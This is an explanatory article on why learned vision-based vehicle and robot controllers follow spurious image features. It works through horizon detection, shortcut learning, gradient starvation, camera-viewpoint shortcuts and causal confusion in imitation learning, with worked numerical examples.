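# False visual cues in learned navigation: why vision-based controllers follow features that only resemble the target

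## Vision-based control and the kinds of false cue

A vision-based controller turns camera images into commands for a vehicle, such as a steering angle for a car or thrust and turn rates for a drone. Most such controllers now contain a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers that engineers fit to example data. The target is the part of the scene that should determine the command, such as the road, the horizon or the centreline of a runway. Sometimes a controller instead acts on a false cue, an image feature that is not the target (the research literature mostly says "spurious feature").

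A small aircraft can keep its wings level by using its forward camera to track the line between sky and ground. This line is flat over a plain, so any slope in the image comes from the aircraft's own bank. In mountains, however, the line may be a sloping ridge. A controller that treats the ridge as the horizon will bank the aircraft to match it, even though the camera and software are working as designed.

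This example is hypothetical, but the method behind it exists. Ettinger, Nechyba and colleagues at the University of Florida described it in *Towards Flight Autonomy* in the early 2000s. Their program searches for the straight line across the image that leaves the colours on each side most uniform. It then takes the bank angle as arctan *m*, where *m* is the slope of the line, so a ridge that climbs one pixel for every six across would give a bank angle of about nine and a half degrees. The program found the horizon correctly more than 99.9% of the time over roads, buildings, meadows, woods and a lake, but the list of terrain includes no mountains. Dumble and Gibbens (2012) warned in *Horizon Profile Detection for Attitude Determination* that straight-line fits are very prone to error where the real horizon is not straight.

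Ettinger and colleagues wrote their rules by hand. In *Adaptive Sampling-based Particle Filter for Visual-inertial Gimbal in the Wild* (2022), a neural network identifies the sky, but the software still fits a straight line to its edge and calculates the roll angle from the slope. The true target is the horizon line, not the edge of the sky. *Horizon Lines in the Wild* (2016) defines the horizon line by gravity, as the line in the image where level planes vanish, and distinguishes it from the skyline, where sky and ground meet.

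### From one image to the next

The Florida aircraft shows the whole chain from image to movement in its simplest form. The group's companion paper, *Vision-Guided Flight Stability and Autonomy for Micro Air Vehicles*, by Ettinger, Nechyba and colleagues, describes the system. The aircraft, 18 inches across, radioed its video to a computer on the ground. The computer found the horizon line, smoothed the estimate over time and compared the aircraft's bank and pitch with the desired values. A simple feedback rule converted each difference into a movement of the control surfaces, which made the aircraft roll or pitch. A new image arrived every thirtieth of a second. Flights under this control lasted more than ten minutes.

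A vision-based controller operates in closed loop, meaning that each command changes what the camera records next. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a critique of a driving benchmark, describes ordinary driving the same way, since what a driver encounters depends on what the driver did earlier, including any mistakes. A false cue can therefore alter the controller's whole path, whereas in a single photograph it would cause one wrong answer.

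### Two designs

In some systems, a network estimates a quantity that a person can name, and a separate controller acts on the estimate. Smolyanskiy, Kamenev and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Low-Flying Autonomous MAV Trail Navigation using Deep Neural Networks*, built one to fly a drone along forest trails. Their network, TrailNet, estimates the probabilities that the drone faces left, straight or right relative to the trail, and a matching set for its sideways position. The controller subtracts the left probability from the right in each set, multiplies each difference by ten degrees and adds the results. If the network gives 0.8 to facing right and 0.1 to facing left, and its left and right position probabilities are equal, the drone turns seven degrees to the left.

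*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone that follows the same plan at up to 100 km/h. One network marks the pixels that belong to the racing gates. Software combines those pixels with motion-sensor readings and a model of the drone to estimate where it is, and a second, very small network turns the estimate into motor commands 500 times a second. In April 2025 the drone beat three human world champions in a knockout race in Abu Dhabi.

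An end-to-end controller has no such named quantity between its input and its output. PilotNet, Nvidia's steering network, takes in a road image and outputs the inverse of a turning radius. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning*, note that the layers that pick out features can't be clearly separated from the layers that steer. Nascivera, Geles and Scaramuzza (2026), in *End-to-End Image-Goal Navigation for Agile Quadrotors via Recurrent State Distillation*, fly a drone with a network that receives the current camera image, a photograph of the place to reach and its own last command. The network outputs thrust and three turn rates 50 times a second, without any measurement of position, speed or attitude. The drone reached the goal on 82.3% of 1,000 simulated flights and on 21 of 25 real ones.

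Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the label "end-to-end" has become loose. Many driving systems called end-to-end maintain an internal map-like view of the scene or a list of objects, and some output a planned path instead of a steering angle. They count as end-to-end because their designers train the parts together for the final driving behaviour.

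For false cues, the design matters mostly because it determines where engineers can see an error. They can log TrailNet's estimate and compare it with the true direction of the trail. With PilotNet, they can check only the steering, which can be correct even when the network is following a false cue. A readable estimate does not make a controller safe, however, because the estimate itself can be wrong, like the bank angle in the ridge case.

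### Training, and leaving the training conditions

A policy is the learned function that maps images, and sometimes other inputs, to commands. Imitation learning fits the policy to an expert's commands. PilotNet's expert was a human driver, and each training example paired a video frame with the driver's steering at that moment. The engineers added artificial views from off-centre and turned positions, and adjusted the steering for each to bring the car back to the middle of the lane.

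Reinforcement learning instead lets the policy act and adjusts it to earn more of a numerical reward. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), a real car learned to follow a lane from a single camera, and the reward was the distance it covered before the safety driver took control. Nascivera and colleagues used both methods. They first trained a "teacher" that received exact positions and speeds from the simulator, then trained an image-based policy to imitate it, and finally improved that policy by reinforcement learning, with rewards for progress towards the goal and a penalty for failure. A training algorithm can use a steering angle or a distance driven to measure how well the policy did, but neither identifies the part of the image that mattered.

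The training distribution is the range of conditions that the training examples cover and how often each occurs. TrailNet's training images come from hikes in the Swiss Alps and trails in the Pacific Northwest. If the same drone flew along a desert track, the images would differ in colour, texture and the shape of the path's edge. This difference between training and use is called a distribution shift, and the desert images are off-distribution.

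The policy can also cause a shift itself, even on a road it knows. A small steering error carries the car to a position the expert seldom occupied, where the policy has few training examples and may err more. Open-loop tests miss this because they feed the policy recorded images, so the next image shows the view from the human driver's car no matter how the policy steers. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats open-loop scores as auxiliary evidence because they cannot measure accumulating errors or recovery.

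*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much worse driving models can do when they control the car. Four leading models planned turns successfully in 86–95% of cases on frames from logged human drives. When six such models drove turns themselves in photorealistic simulators, they passed 36% on average, under a more lenient rule. One model's plan strayed more than a metre from the human path on 2–3% of the frames inside junctions when it started from the human driver's positions, and on 12% when it continued from positions it had reached itself. Gao and colleagues did not trace these failures to false cues, so the cause of the gap between the tests remains unknown.

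Open-loop scores carry some information about closed-loop performance. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) cites work at the robotaxi company Waymo in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way as models within one family grew larger. The relation did not hold across different families.

### Accompanying cues and look-alikes

Bojarski and colleagues devised a way to highlight the image regions that most influenced PilotNet's steering. On a road without painted lanes it highlighted parked cars, and elsewhere the grass at the road's edge. They count this in the network's favour because human drivers use the same hints, which is reasonable on roads like those in the training data. But grass is an accompanying cue, meaning that it occurred together with the target in training, so a policy that relied on it scored well. Such a policy can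 fail where grass no longer reliably marks the road's edges, such as on a road with grass on one side and gravel on the other, or beside a lawn that runs off at an angle.

A look-alike, by contrast, was rare or absent in training, so the policy could not have learned to rely on it. The policy may even have learned the right feature, but too loosely. For example, "a long edge with bright above and dark below" describes the horizon over a plain, but it also describes a ridge. A runway marking that resembles the centreline is also a look-alike if it is on an airfield that no training flight visited.

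The nearest published counterpart to this distinction comes from image classification. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, consider features *z* that do not determine the correct label *y*. They write *p* for probabilities in training and *q* for probabilities in the test, and split the features into a set S, which occur in only one of the two, and a set T, which occur in both. Each set gives rise to its own kind of shift:

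$$D_{\mathrm{div}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{S} |p(z)-q(z)|\,dz$$

$$D_{\mathrm{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{T} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y}|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

Diversity shift, the upper quantity, grows with the share of features that are new or have vanished. Correlation shift, the lower one, grows when familiar features stop predicting the same labels. Suppose a strip of grass marks the road's edge in 95% of the training scenes that contain grass, but in 50% of such scenes in a new town. With two labels, "edge here" and "no edge here", the sum over *y* is 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9. The square root gives this change more weight when grass is common in both places. An accompanying cue that fails is an example of correlation shift. A look-alike that never occurred in training falls under diversity shift, but accounts for only a small part of it, because most new features, such as an unfamiliar kind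 of asphalt, don't resemble any target.

Ye and colleagues then compared plain training with methods designed to handle shifts. Most of the methods beat plain training on at most one of the two kinds of shift. On four datasets where diversity shift dominated, only three of fifteen methods ranked above plain training, and the best averaged 71.1% accuracy, against 70.5% for plain training. The datasets contain photographs and medical images, so these numbers do not carry over to steering. Still, a method that stops a controller from relying on grass may do nothing about ridges.

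A cue that accompanies the target is present in the training images, where an engineer can look for it. The usual remedy, according to *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), is to rebalance the data so that the cue no longer goes with the label, though this often requires knowing in advance which correlation will break. If every training road has grass beside it, for example, engineers know to film roads without grass. A look-alike is absent from the training images, so engineers must either guess which objects in a new place might pass for the target and add them as counterexamples, or give the controller a second source of information, such as a gravity sensor beside the camera.

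The boundary between these kinds of false cue is not perfectly sharp. Over flat land the skyline always coincides with the true horizon, so the skyline could itself be called an accompanying cue that fails in the mountains. Asking whether the particular object, here the ridge, occurred in training settles most cases. The answer also helps in choosing a remedy. Reweighting flights over plains will not teach a controller to separate the skyline from the horizon, because the two coincide in all of those flights.

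Blur, darkness and glare differ from false cues because they hide the target without putting a substitute in the image. The Chinese technology site 快科技 (2026), in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件*, relaying the American outlet Electrek, reported on a US regulator's investigation of nine crashes, one of them fatal, in Teslas with the company's driving software switched on. Sun glare, fog or dust had degraded the cameras. Controllers can use other information to compensate when the target is lost briefly. Bahnam and colleagues' racing drone copes with 50% corrupted images because its motion model and sensors maintain the position estimate in the meantime.

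The Florida aircraft also had a safeguard against bad frames. Its software compared the colours on each side of the detected horizon line with those of recent sky and ground. If they did not match and the aircraft's recent pitch did not explain the difference, the software used the previous frame's estimate. This check catches video noise, but a ridge would probably pass it, since the pixels above a ridge look like sky and those below look like ground.

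## How training picks a cue that only accompanies the target

In shortcut learning, a model learns a rule that relies on cues accompanying the target in the training data. The rule works on that data but fails where the cues no longer accompany the target. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that many failures of deep learning are symptoms of this one problem. It often occurs even when nothing went wrong in training, because the best possible rule for the training data uses the cue.

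### When the best rule includes the cue

In a simple example, a small patch of a road image has a label *y*, which is +1 if the road's edge runs through the patch and −1 if it does not. Both labels are equally common. The true feature *x* measures how sharply the patch changes from asphalt to something else. Shadows and worn surfaces disturb this measurement, so *x* equals *y* plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The accompanying cue *c* is +1 if the patch contains grass and −1 if it doesn't. It equals *y* in 95% of the training images, independently of the noise in *x*.

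Bayes' rule tells us how much weight each feature deserves. The two features are independent once the label is fixed, so their evidence adds up when we express it as the logarithm of the odds. For *x*, we compare two bell curves centred on +1 and −1, and the logarithm of their ratio is 2*x*. For the cue, it is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 in whichever direction the cue points. The total is

$$s = 2x + 2.94\,c$$

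and the best classifier answers "edge" when *s* is positive. No other rule based on these two features makes fewer errors under the training conditions.

Now consider a patch that does contain an edge. If it also contains grass, the classifier errs only when *x* falls below −1.47, so it is right 99.3% of the time. If the grass is missing, *x* has to exceed 1.47, which happens 32% of the time. Patches without an edge mirror these numbers. The accuracy in any new place therefore depends on how often the grass agrees with the edge:

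| Rule | Training conditions (cue right in 95%) | Cue random | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True feature and cue | 96% | 66% | 32% |
| True feature alone | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Cue alone | 95% | 50% | 0% |

After a moderate shift, the combined rule still outperforms the true feature alone, as long as the grass cue is correct in more than about 77% of patches. Below that, the combined rule performs worse, even though it did better in training, and testing on more images from the same roads would not reveal this.

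Adding the true feature to the cue raises training accuracy by only one percentage point, so a policy gains little in training from using the road's edge. A clear view of the target helps a lot. If the noise were half as large, the weight on *x* would rise from 2 to 8, and the combined rule would still be right 90% of the time when the cue is reversed.

Grass is only one example. The vehicle's own recent motion can serve as an accompanying cue too.

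### Why networks lean on the cue even more

In much ordinary driving, the road is plainly visible, so the true feature determines the label by itself and the best rule gives the grass no weight. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, showed that standard training can still produce a model that relies on the cue. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples of 300 numbers each. One number was the label itself. Another was a cue that agreed with the label 90% of the time and was ten times as large. The other 298 were noise. The model reached 100% accuracy in training, but its accuracy was under 40%, worse than random guessing, on test data where the cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

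Their explanation concerns the margin, which is the model's score multiplied by the correct label. On data that a linear model can separate perfectly, gradient descent (the usual procedure for adjusting weights to reduce error) drifts towards the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. The cue is ten times as large as the true feature, so it needs a weight of only 0.1 to achieve this margin wherever it is right, while the true feature would need a weight of 1. The cue is wrong in about 100 training examples, which the model memorises using chance patterns in the noise. If a road follower does the same, a few grassless roads in the training set may not stop it relying on grass, because the network can recognise those particular roads by a barn or a row of poles.

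Cue size is one example of what Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call availability, or how easily a network can extract a feature from the input. They distinguish it from predictivity, or how reliably the feature indicates the label. They generated data with two features, worked out the best classifier mathematically, and measured how much more a trained network relied on the easier feature than that classifier did. The harder feature was right 90% of the time. When the easier feature was right only 85% of the time but was 64 times as large in the input, networks relied on it too much, and adding layers increased this over-reliance.

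Linear models showed little excess in these tests, which seems to contradict Puli and colleagues. The results probably differ because Hermann and colleagues' inputs contained only the two features, with no noise that a linear model could use to memorise exceptions.

A feature's size and colour also affect its availability. In one test, the colours of a circle and a square were both cues to the correct label, and a standard image network favoured the larger shape even when its colour was the less reliable cue. In another, networks had to tell water birds from land birds. When Hermann and colleagues shrank the background or removed its colour, the networks did better on birds shown against the other group's usual background. Grass, sky and tree lines fill much of a typical road image, while a lane marking covers few pixels, so by this reasoning the scenery is often easier to learn from.

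How much easier does a cue have to be? *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for a linear model whose true feature is always right. Let the true feature have strength β<sub>c</sub>, and let the cue have strength β<sub>s</sub> and agree with the label in a fraction α of the examples. The cue dominates early learning when

$$\beta_s\,(2\alpha-1) > \beta_c$$

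The two sides are proportional to the first update that gradient descent makes to each weight. For a cue that is right 95% of the time, 2α − 1 is 0.9, so the cue needs to be only about 11% stronger than the target. Reliability and ease are also partly linked. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured higher availability for cues that correlated more closely with the label.

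Robot policies show a similar preference. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Up Strategically*, trained six policies on demonstrations in which each colour always appeared on one type of object. They then told the policies to grasp objects that weren't there, such as a blue cup when the table held a blue star and a red cup. All six followed colour more often than shape, though training gave them no reason to prefer it. They chose the colour match in 59% to 79% of the trials where they went for either match.

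### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple functions rather than complex ones. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to give the label. The trained networks' answers depended entirely on the digit, and swapping the photograph did not change them. Larger networks and the usual training safeguards made no difference.

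The 2026 work also finds, however, that the strongest components of the trained networks generally do respond to the photographs. If that is right, a network can contain a complex feature that has almost no effect on its output, and a remedy might only have to increase that effect.

Simplicity bias does not always favour the false cue. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) marked images of digits with a pixel that gave away the answer, then compared two optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights to reduce its errors. When the pixel was faint, plain stochastic gradient descent, which has the stronger simplicity bias, did better than Muon because the digit was the dominant feature. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better because it learns both features together. The same bias can therefore help a road-following controller if the road stands out more than the verge, but mislead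 it if the verge stands out more.

### Gradient starvation

A network changes its weights in response to its errors, so examples it already handles well contribute little to further learning. If one feature is enough to handle most examples, the network may never learn the others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation.

The road example shows how much a cue learned first can slow learning of the true feature. With the usual classification loss, each image pulls on the weights in proportion to 1/(1 + e<sup>*m*</sup>), where *m* is its margin. Before training, every margin is zero, so every image pulls with a strength of 0.5. Suppose the weight on grass reaches 2.94 before the weight on the road's edge has moved. The 95% of images in which the grass cue is correct then pull with a strength of only 0.05, while the 5% in which it is wrong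 pull with a strength of 0.95. The average pull towards the true feature has dropped from 0.5 to 0.095, and half of what remains comes from that 5%. This simple model would still reach the best weights eventually, but more slowly. If the grass cue were correct in every training image, the pull would fade towards zero.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) proved that, in simplified networks with two features whose learning interacts, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. They also trained a small network to separate two curved clouds of points. When they moved the clouds slightly apart, so that a straight line could barely divide them, the network used only the points' horizontal position. Neither longer training nor a different optimiser made it use the vertical position as well.

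Their results on a dataset of coloured digits are weaker evidence. The network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% on a test where colour usually indicated the wrong label. But in training, colour matched the label in 80–90% of the images and the shape of the digit matched it in only 75%, so even the best rule for the training data would follow colour. Accuracy would therefore fall sharply on the test even without starvation.

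Pezeshki and colleagues' experiment on photographs of celebrities is more convincing. The task was to tell blond hair from dark, which anyone can do by looking at the hair. The network was right 94.6% of the time on average, but only 40.4% of the time for blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training images. A penalty derived from their theory to stop features from starving one another raised the accuracy for blond men to 83.2%, which is decent evidence that starvation caused much of the error.

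### Camera viewpoint as a cue in robot data

Apart from the test of colour against shape, these experiments involve classifying still images or artificial data. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) studies how shortcuts arise in policies that control robot arms. These are not vehicles, but any camera-based controller could pick up the same cue, the position of the camera.

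Many of the policies Xing and colleagues examined are vision-language-action models, large pretrained networks that map images and a written instruction to robot actions. Three policies had trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes that many laboratories recorded separately. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three picked up a can of Coke instead. Both tasks occurred in the training data, but in different sub-datasets with different scenery. The policies had apparently learned to choose the task from how the scene looked.

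Xing and colleagues blame two properties of the data. One is low diversity within each sub-dataset, and the other is high disparity between sub-datasets. To measure them, they used pretrained networks to turn the first image of each episode into a feature vector, a list of numbers that describes the image. For two such vectors *a* and *b*, the diversity of a sub-dataset *D<sub>i</sub>* and the disparity among *m* sub-datasets are

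$$S_{\mathrm{diversity}} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{a,b\sim D_i}\!\left[e^{-t\lVert a-b\rVert^2}\right]}$$

$$S_{\mathrm{disparity}} = \frac{m(m-1)}{\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim D_i,\,b\sim D_j}\!\left[e^{-t\lVert a-b\rVert^2}\right]}$$

The exponential is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for very different ones, and *t* sets how alike two images must be to count as similar. A sub-dataset of identical images has a diversity of 1. If *t* were 20 and every pair of images had a squared distance of 0.2, the diversity would be about 55. The robot sub-datasets were far less diverse than common collections of photographs. Even DROID, a recent one designed for variety, fell short by several orders of magnitude. The sub-datasets also had little in common, with only 165 of 182,158 tasks occurring in more than one.

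A short calculation links these properties to shortcuts. Let *u* be the task and *v* the viewpoint, and suppose that two equally large sub-datasets share no tasks and no viewpoints. Within each, task and viewpoint vary independently. Xing and colleagues measure the link between *u* and *v* by their normalised mutual information, which is 0 if the viewpoint reveals nothing about the task and 1 if each determines the other. It comes to

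$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{4}{C_{\mathrm{diversity}} + 4}$$

where *C*<sub>diversity</sub> adds up the entropies, in bits, of the tasks and viewpoints within the two sub-datasets. With one task and one viewpoint in each, it is zero and the link is perfect. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each, it is 8 and the link falls to a third.

That drop overstates the improvement. In absolute terms, the viewpoint still provides one full bit, because it reveals which sub-dataset the scene belongs to and so rules out half of the tasks. Diversity reduces the cue's relative contribution, but removing the cue requires overlap between the sub-datasets.

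Xing and colleagues' second formula for overlap sets an upper limit on the link, which falls to zero when the sub-datasets share all their tasks and viewpoints. This limit holds if the shared items are equally common in both sub-datasets, but not in general. Suppose both contain the same two tasks and the same two viewpoints, but one uses the first task and the first viewpoint 99% of the time each, and the other uses the second task and the second viewpoint 99% of the time each. The formula gives zero, but the viewpoint still matches the task in 98% of all demonstrations, so a small amount of overlap is not enough to remove the link.

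### The LIBERO experiments

Xing and colleagues tested these ideas in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm has to put a bowl on a red plate. The tasks differ in where the bowl starts, and the instruction names that place. The demonstrations, 200 per task, formed two sub-datasets, each with its own starting positions and range of camera angles. In the test, a policy saw positions from one sub-dataset at camera angles from the other. People watched the videos and scored each trial 1 if the robot attempted the task that matched the viewpoint, 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, and 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous.

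The experiments used three policies: Diffusion Policy, which receives images but no instruction, and two vision-language-action models, MiniVLA and π0. π0 had already been trained on large amounts of robot data. When the ranges of viewing angles were narrow and far apart, all three policies relied completely on the viewpoint and never succeeded in the swapped test. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together reduced this reliance until it disappeared, and the policies began to succeed only later, so a policy that has stopped following a false cue may still not have learned the task. More starting positions also helped, except for Diffusion Policy, perhaps because it had no instruction indicating what mattered.

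The same pattern appeared on a real arm. After training on two objects, each filmed from its own camera position, π0 had a shortcut score of 0.6 and succeeded in 20% of the swapped trials. Xing and colleagues then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions. The score fell to 0 and success rose to 75%. This change added both data and overlap in camera positions, so either could explain the improvement. But when they instead generated artificial views of the original demonstrations from the other camera position, without adding new demonstrations, the score fell to 0.15 and success rose to 55%, which suggests that the overlap helped. Each condition had only ten trials, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

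### Why more data may not help

More varied training data can make the problem worse. In another LIBERO test, Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each of the ten tasks its own, so each viewpoint identified a single task. MiniVLA's success in the swapped test dropped to zero. A car maker could create a similar problem by collecting data in ten new towns, each with its own kind of verge and typical road layout. *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, by Shi, Chen and colleagues, also challenges the idea that more diverse robot data is always better.

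Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when the amount of data matters. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The description has to include the rule *p* itself, which costs *L*(*p*) bits, plus an average of *D*(*p*) extra bits for each of the *N* examples because the rule's predictions are imperfect. Training should then settle on the rule with the smallest

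$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

With few examples the cost of the rule dominates, and a simple rule based on the cue wins. A more complex rule based on the target takes over once *N* exceeds

$$N^{*} = \frac{L_{\mathrm{target}} - L_{\mathrm{cue}}}{D_{\mathrm{cue}} - D_{\mathrm{target}}}$$

If the target rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the cue rule but saves a tenth of a bit per image, the switch from the cue to the target comes at 100,000 images. If the cue predicts the training labels as well as the target does, the target rule saves nothing per image, and no amount of data brings about the switch. This happens in LIBERO when each viewpoint is paired with one task, because more demonstrations of the same kind leave the viewpoint just as predictive.

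Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of digits with an added colour and a small watermark. Across many variants of the task, the dataset size at which networks switched features closely matched the prediction (a correlation of 0.976). The watermarks were hard to learn but predicted the labels very well within the training environments, and with enough data the networks switched from the digit's shape to the watermarks. Similarly, a very large dataset could let a driving policy recognise individual training towns and rely on their local habits. But the networks in the study learned from scratch on small images, and nobody knows at what scale, if any, a driving policy would make that switch.

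### Equally accurate policies that behave differently

The data alone don't determine which rule a network learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) introduced the term underspecification for cases where several models perform equally well under the training conditions but differ in use. According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), they showed that this problem is pervasive across areas of machine learning.

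Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, found that a robot policy can learn to follow a background that only accompanies the target. A simulated robot was instructed to place a block on a blue mat to its left or a red mat to its right. In training, the background was brown for every placement on the left and white for every placement on the right. With these pairings, the vision-language-action model SmolVLA succeeded in 98% of trials, and a version whose action-producing part started from random weights, without earlier training on robot actions, succeeded in 95%. When the backgrounds were swapped, SmolVLA never went for the side that had been paired with the background in training, while the other version always did.

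SmolVLA did not follow the false cue in that test, but it completed only 5% of the tasks with swapped backgrounds.

Gerigk and colleagues also looked inside several models by blocking the connections from the image to the action-producing part, one layer at a time. The image pushed all of these models towards the cue in the early layers. In some models the instruction corrected this in later layers, but the correction was weak or absent in those most prone to the shortcut.

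Even the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples, can affect which cue a controller follows. In the LIBERO test with the largest difference in viewpoint, Gerigk and colleagues trained a SmolVLA variant with an older image-and-language component three times on the same data. Its success rate with familiar pairings had a standard deviation of only 4 percentage points. It followed the viewpoint in an average of 45% of swapped trials, but with a standard deviation of 26 points.

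## False cues that come from demonstrations and rewards

Unlike grass and camera positions, which belong to the scenery, other false cues come from how the expert behaved while recording the demonstrations or from where the designers happened to put the reward. A policy can follow some of these even on a road it knows.

### Causal confusion

For example, a camera behind the driver's head might film both the road and the dashboard, where a lamp lights up whenever the driver brakes. Braking lasts for many frames, so the lamp is already on in nearly every braking frame. A policy can therefore match the driver almost perfectly with the rule "brake when the lamp is on", but a policy that follows this rule never starts braking. When a pedestrian steps into the road, the lamp is off, so the policy does not brake and the lamp stays off. If engineers cover the dashboard in the images, the same network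 has to use the pedestrian as its cue instead.

The example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019). Causal confusion occurs when a policy mistakes something that merely accompanies the expert's action for its cause. The lamp is such a cue. In the recordings, the driver operated it, so it carried information about what the driver had seen. Unlike grass, the lamp becomes useless once the policy takes over, because it then reflects only the policy's last command.

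To measure the effect, de Haan and colleagues used five simulated tasks: a car that has to rock its way out of a valley, a one-legged hopping robot and three Atari games. For each task they trained two policies with identical networks on the same demonstrations. One policy also received the expert's previous action, which in the Atari games was a small number drawn on the screen. The other received random noise instead, or the unaltered image. Both policies predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out demonstrations. But when run on the tasks, the policies that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the policy that received the number predicted the expert's actions more accurately but scored lower.

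They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy that received the car's recent path as well as the current image predicted the recorded driving better than a policy without the path (a perplexity, or prediction error, of 0.83 against 0.99). But it drove worse, with 2.9 interventions against 1.3 and 6.5 collisions against 3.4. These results fit causal confusion, though they don't show which part of the path misled the policy.

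Statistics on the recordings may not reveal the false cue. In the valley task, the expert's action depended on two inputs, which shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with the action. The previous action shared 0.65 bits, although the expert did not use it. A standard correction measures how much information each input adds once the previous state and action are known. Here the correction reduced all three values to below 0.03 bits, because the previous state and action almost completely determine the current state.

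An experiment can separate real cues from false ones. In the car, someone could switch the lamp on by hand and see whether the driver brakes. de Haan and colleagues automated a version of this. They trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs switched off, then ran it with different subsets to find the one that earned the most reward. In the valley and hopping tasks, this identified the correct inputs within tens of trial runs. Images are harder because no single pixel stands for "the lamp", so the method first has to compress each image into a few dozen numbers, each ideally describing one thing. It worked on the Atari games, but the team did not test it on realistic driving.

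### The copycat problem

Few driving policies receive images of their own car's brake lamp, but many receive several recent frames because a single image doesn't reveal how fast the car ahead is moving. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, showed how those extra frames can mislead a policy in the same way as the lamp.

Suppose an expert waits 30 seconds at a red light and then drives for 30 seconds, while a camera records ten frames a second. The expert's commands are 300 frames of "brake" followed by 300 of "throttle". Two successive frames show whether the car is moving, and so roughly what the expert did a moment ago. A policy that repeats that action is wrong on only one of the 600 frames, when the light turns green, while a policy that relies on the light but misreads it in 1% of frames makes six errors. Training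 therefore favours the policy that copies the previous action. But when that policy drives the car itself, the previous action is its own, so after stopping at a red light it keeps braking even when the light turns green.

The copycat problem arises only when the expert's successive actions are similar and the policy can recover past actions from its inputs. Wen and colleagues tested for it in six simulated robot tasks, using policies that received the robot's joint positions at the current and previous steps. They trained a separate network to predict each next action from the nine before it. The prediction error was lower for the policy's actions than for the expert's in all six tasks, and about an eighth as large for the hopping robot. Policies that were more predictable relative to their experts tended to earn less reward. Under some policies, a robot meant to run never moved from rest.

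Discarding past input isn't a good solution either. In five of the six tasks, policies with two steps of input got higher rewards than policies with one, because a single set of joint positions doesn't show how fast the joints are moving. This qualifies the finding that extra input makes control worse, because past input contains both information that the policy needs and a shortcut.

Wen and colleagues tried to remove only the shortcut. A second network, the adversary, tries to recover the previous action *a*<sub>*t*−1</sub> from the policy's internal features *e*<sub>*t*</sub>, and training changes those features to make it fail. The adversary also receives the correct current action *a*<sub>*t*</sub>, so the features are trained to maximise

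$$H(a_{t-1}\mid e_t, a_t)$$

which is the uncertainty about the previous action that remains once the features and the current action are known. Without *a*<sub>*t*</sub> in this formula, training would also strip out whatever the two actions share, and the policy needs that to choose well.

In the hopping task, a policy trained with the adversary had about ten times the plain imitator's prediction error on held-out demonstrations, yet it scored 683 points to the imitator's 293. Adding a penalty on the amount of information in the features raised the score to 1,086, compared with the expert's 1,780. Choosing between these policies by prediction error would have selected the worst one. However, these policies received joint positions, and the improvement was not yet significant with camera images.

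*BPP* (2026), a paper on robot imitation learning, reports that adding past observations still often hurts performance. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a drone policy that copied the last velocity command from its input. When its developers withheld that command, the policy relied on the measured velocity instead, which contains much of the same information. Engineers who remove one input that reveals the previous action therefore have to check whether other inputs reveal it too.

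### The car that does not restart

A policy can make this mistake without seeing past frames if it is given the car's speed. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained policies in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to drive from one image, the car's speed and a navigation instruction. The speed helps the policy tell whether to accelerate or brake. But a stationary car in the recordings almost always stays stationary in the next frame, so the policy learns that zero speed means no throttle. After stopping at a light, it may not start again. They call this the inertia problem.

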